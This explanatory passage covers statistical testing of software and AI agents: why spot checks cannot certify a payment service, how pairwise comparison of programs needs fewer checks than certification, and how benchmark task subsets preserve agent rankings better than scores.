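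A payment service meets almost none of the conditions for relying on a spot check. Many of its faults appear only when a connection drops at the wrong moment and the customer tries again. A customer may not notice a small error in a total, and a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. The formula also depends on inputs in real use being random, but a thief who finds one input that moves money without permission will use it as often as possible. A fault that affects one input in a billion could account for most of the losses. A spot check can show that such a service is unfit for release, but passing one is almost no evidence that the service is safe.

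### Choosing the better of two programs

Finding out which of two programs is better usually takes far fewer checks than showing that either is good enough. You can run both on the same inputs and compare them only on those where one succeeds and the other fails. If the programs are equally good, each is equally likely to succeed on any of these inputs, so the first six would all favour the same program only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5^6). If the better program succeeds where the other fails on 20% of all inputs, and the reverse never happens, about 30 inputs will be enough to find six that favour it. Showing that the better program fails on fewer than 0.1% of inputs would take about 3,000 checks with no failures.

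In one AgentSWE attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol had to improve an agent that searches the web for answers to difficult questions. On 100 new questions, its version did better than the original on 32, worse on one and the same on 67. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of such a lopsided result would be less than one in a hundred million. But the new version still answered only 35 of the 100 questions correctly, so a grader could be certain that it was both better than the original and unreliable.

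Benchmarks can save a lot of money this way:

- *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) ranked AI agents using random subsets of the tasks in several benchmarks. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the ranking had a correlation of 0.932 with the ranking from all the tasks, and the cost fell by an estimated 82%. With 30 tasks per benchmark, the correlation rose to 0.976.
- *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares 24 systems on a chosen subset of 40 tasks. About 97% of all pairs of systems stay in the same order as in the full benchmark. The scores themselves are less exact, with an average difference of 2.3 points and a maximum of 9.8.

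*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) explains why a subset of tasks preserves agents' rankings better than their scores. If the subset is harder than the full benchmark, every agent's score falls, but the order can stay the same. Tasks that about half the agents solve are the most useful for ranking, because tasks that nearly all of them pass or fail don't separate them. Leaving out the easy tasks would be a mistake when certifying a program, since its users need it to handle those too.

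Ranking loses its advantage when both programs are very good or very similar. If one program fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs and the other on 1 in 100,000, a grader needs more than 50,000 inputs to see six on which they differ. The choice of tasks also matters. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 engineering tasks, found that rerunning the agents barely changed their scores and that most of the uncertainty came from which tasks it included. Small leads, such as Claude Opus 5.5's 67.3% over GPT-6 Astra's 63.7%, are therefore doubtful.

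A subset of a benchmark's tests can also closely reproduce a bad ranking. If none of the tests includes two simultaneous bookings, the subset will rank the programs in almost the same order as the full benchmark, but the top-ranked program may still give two groups the same room.
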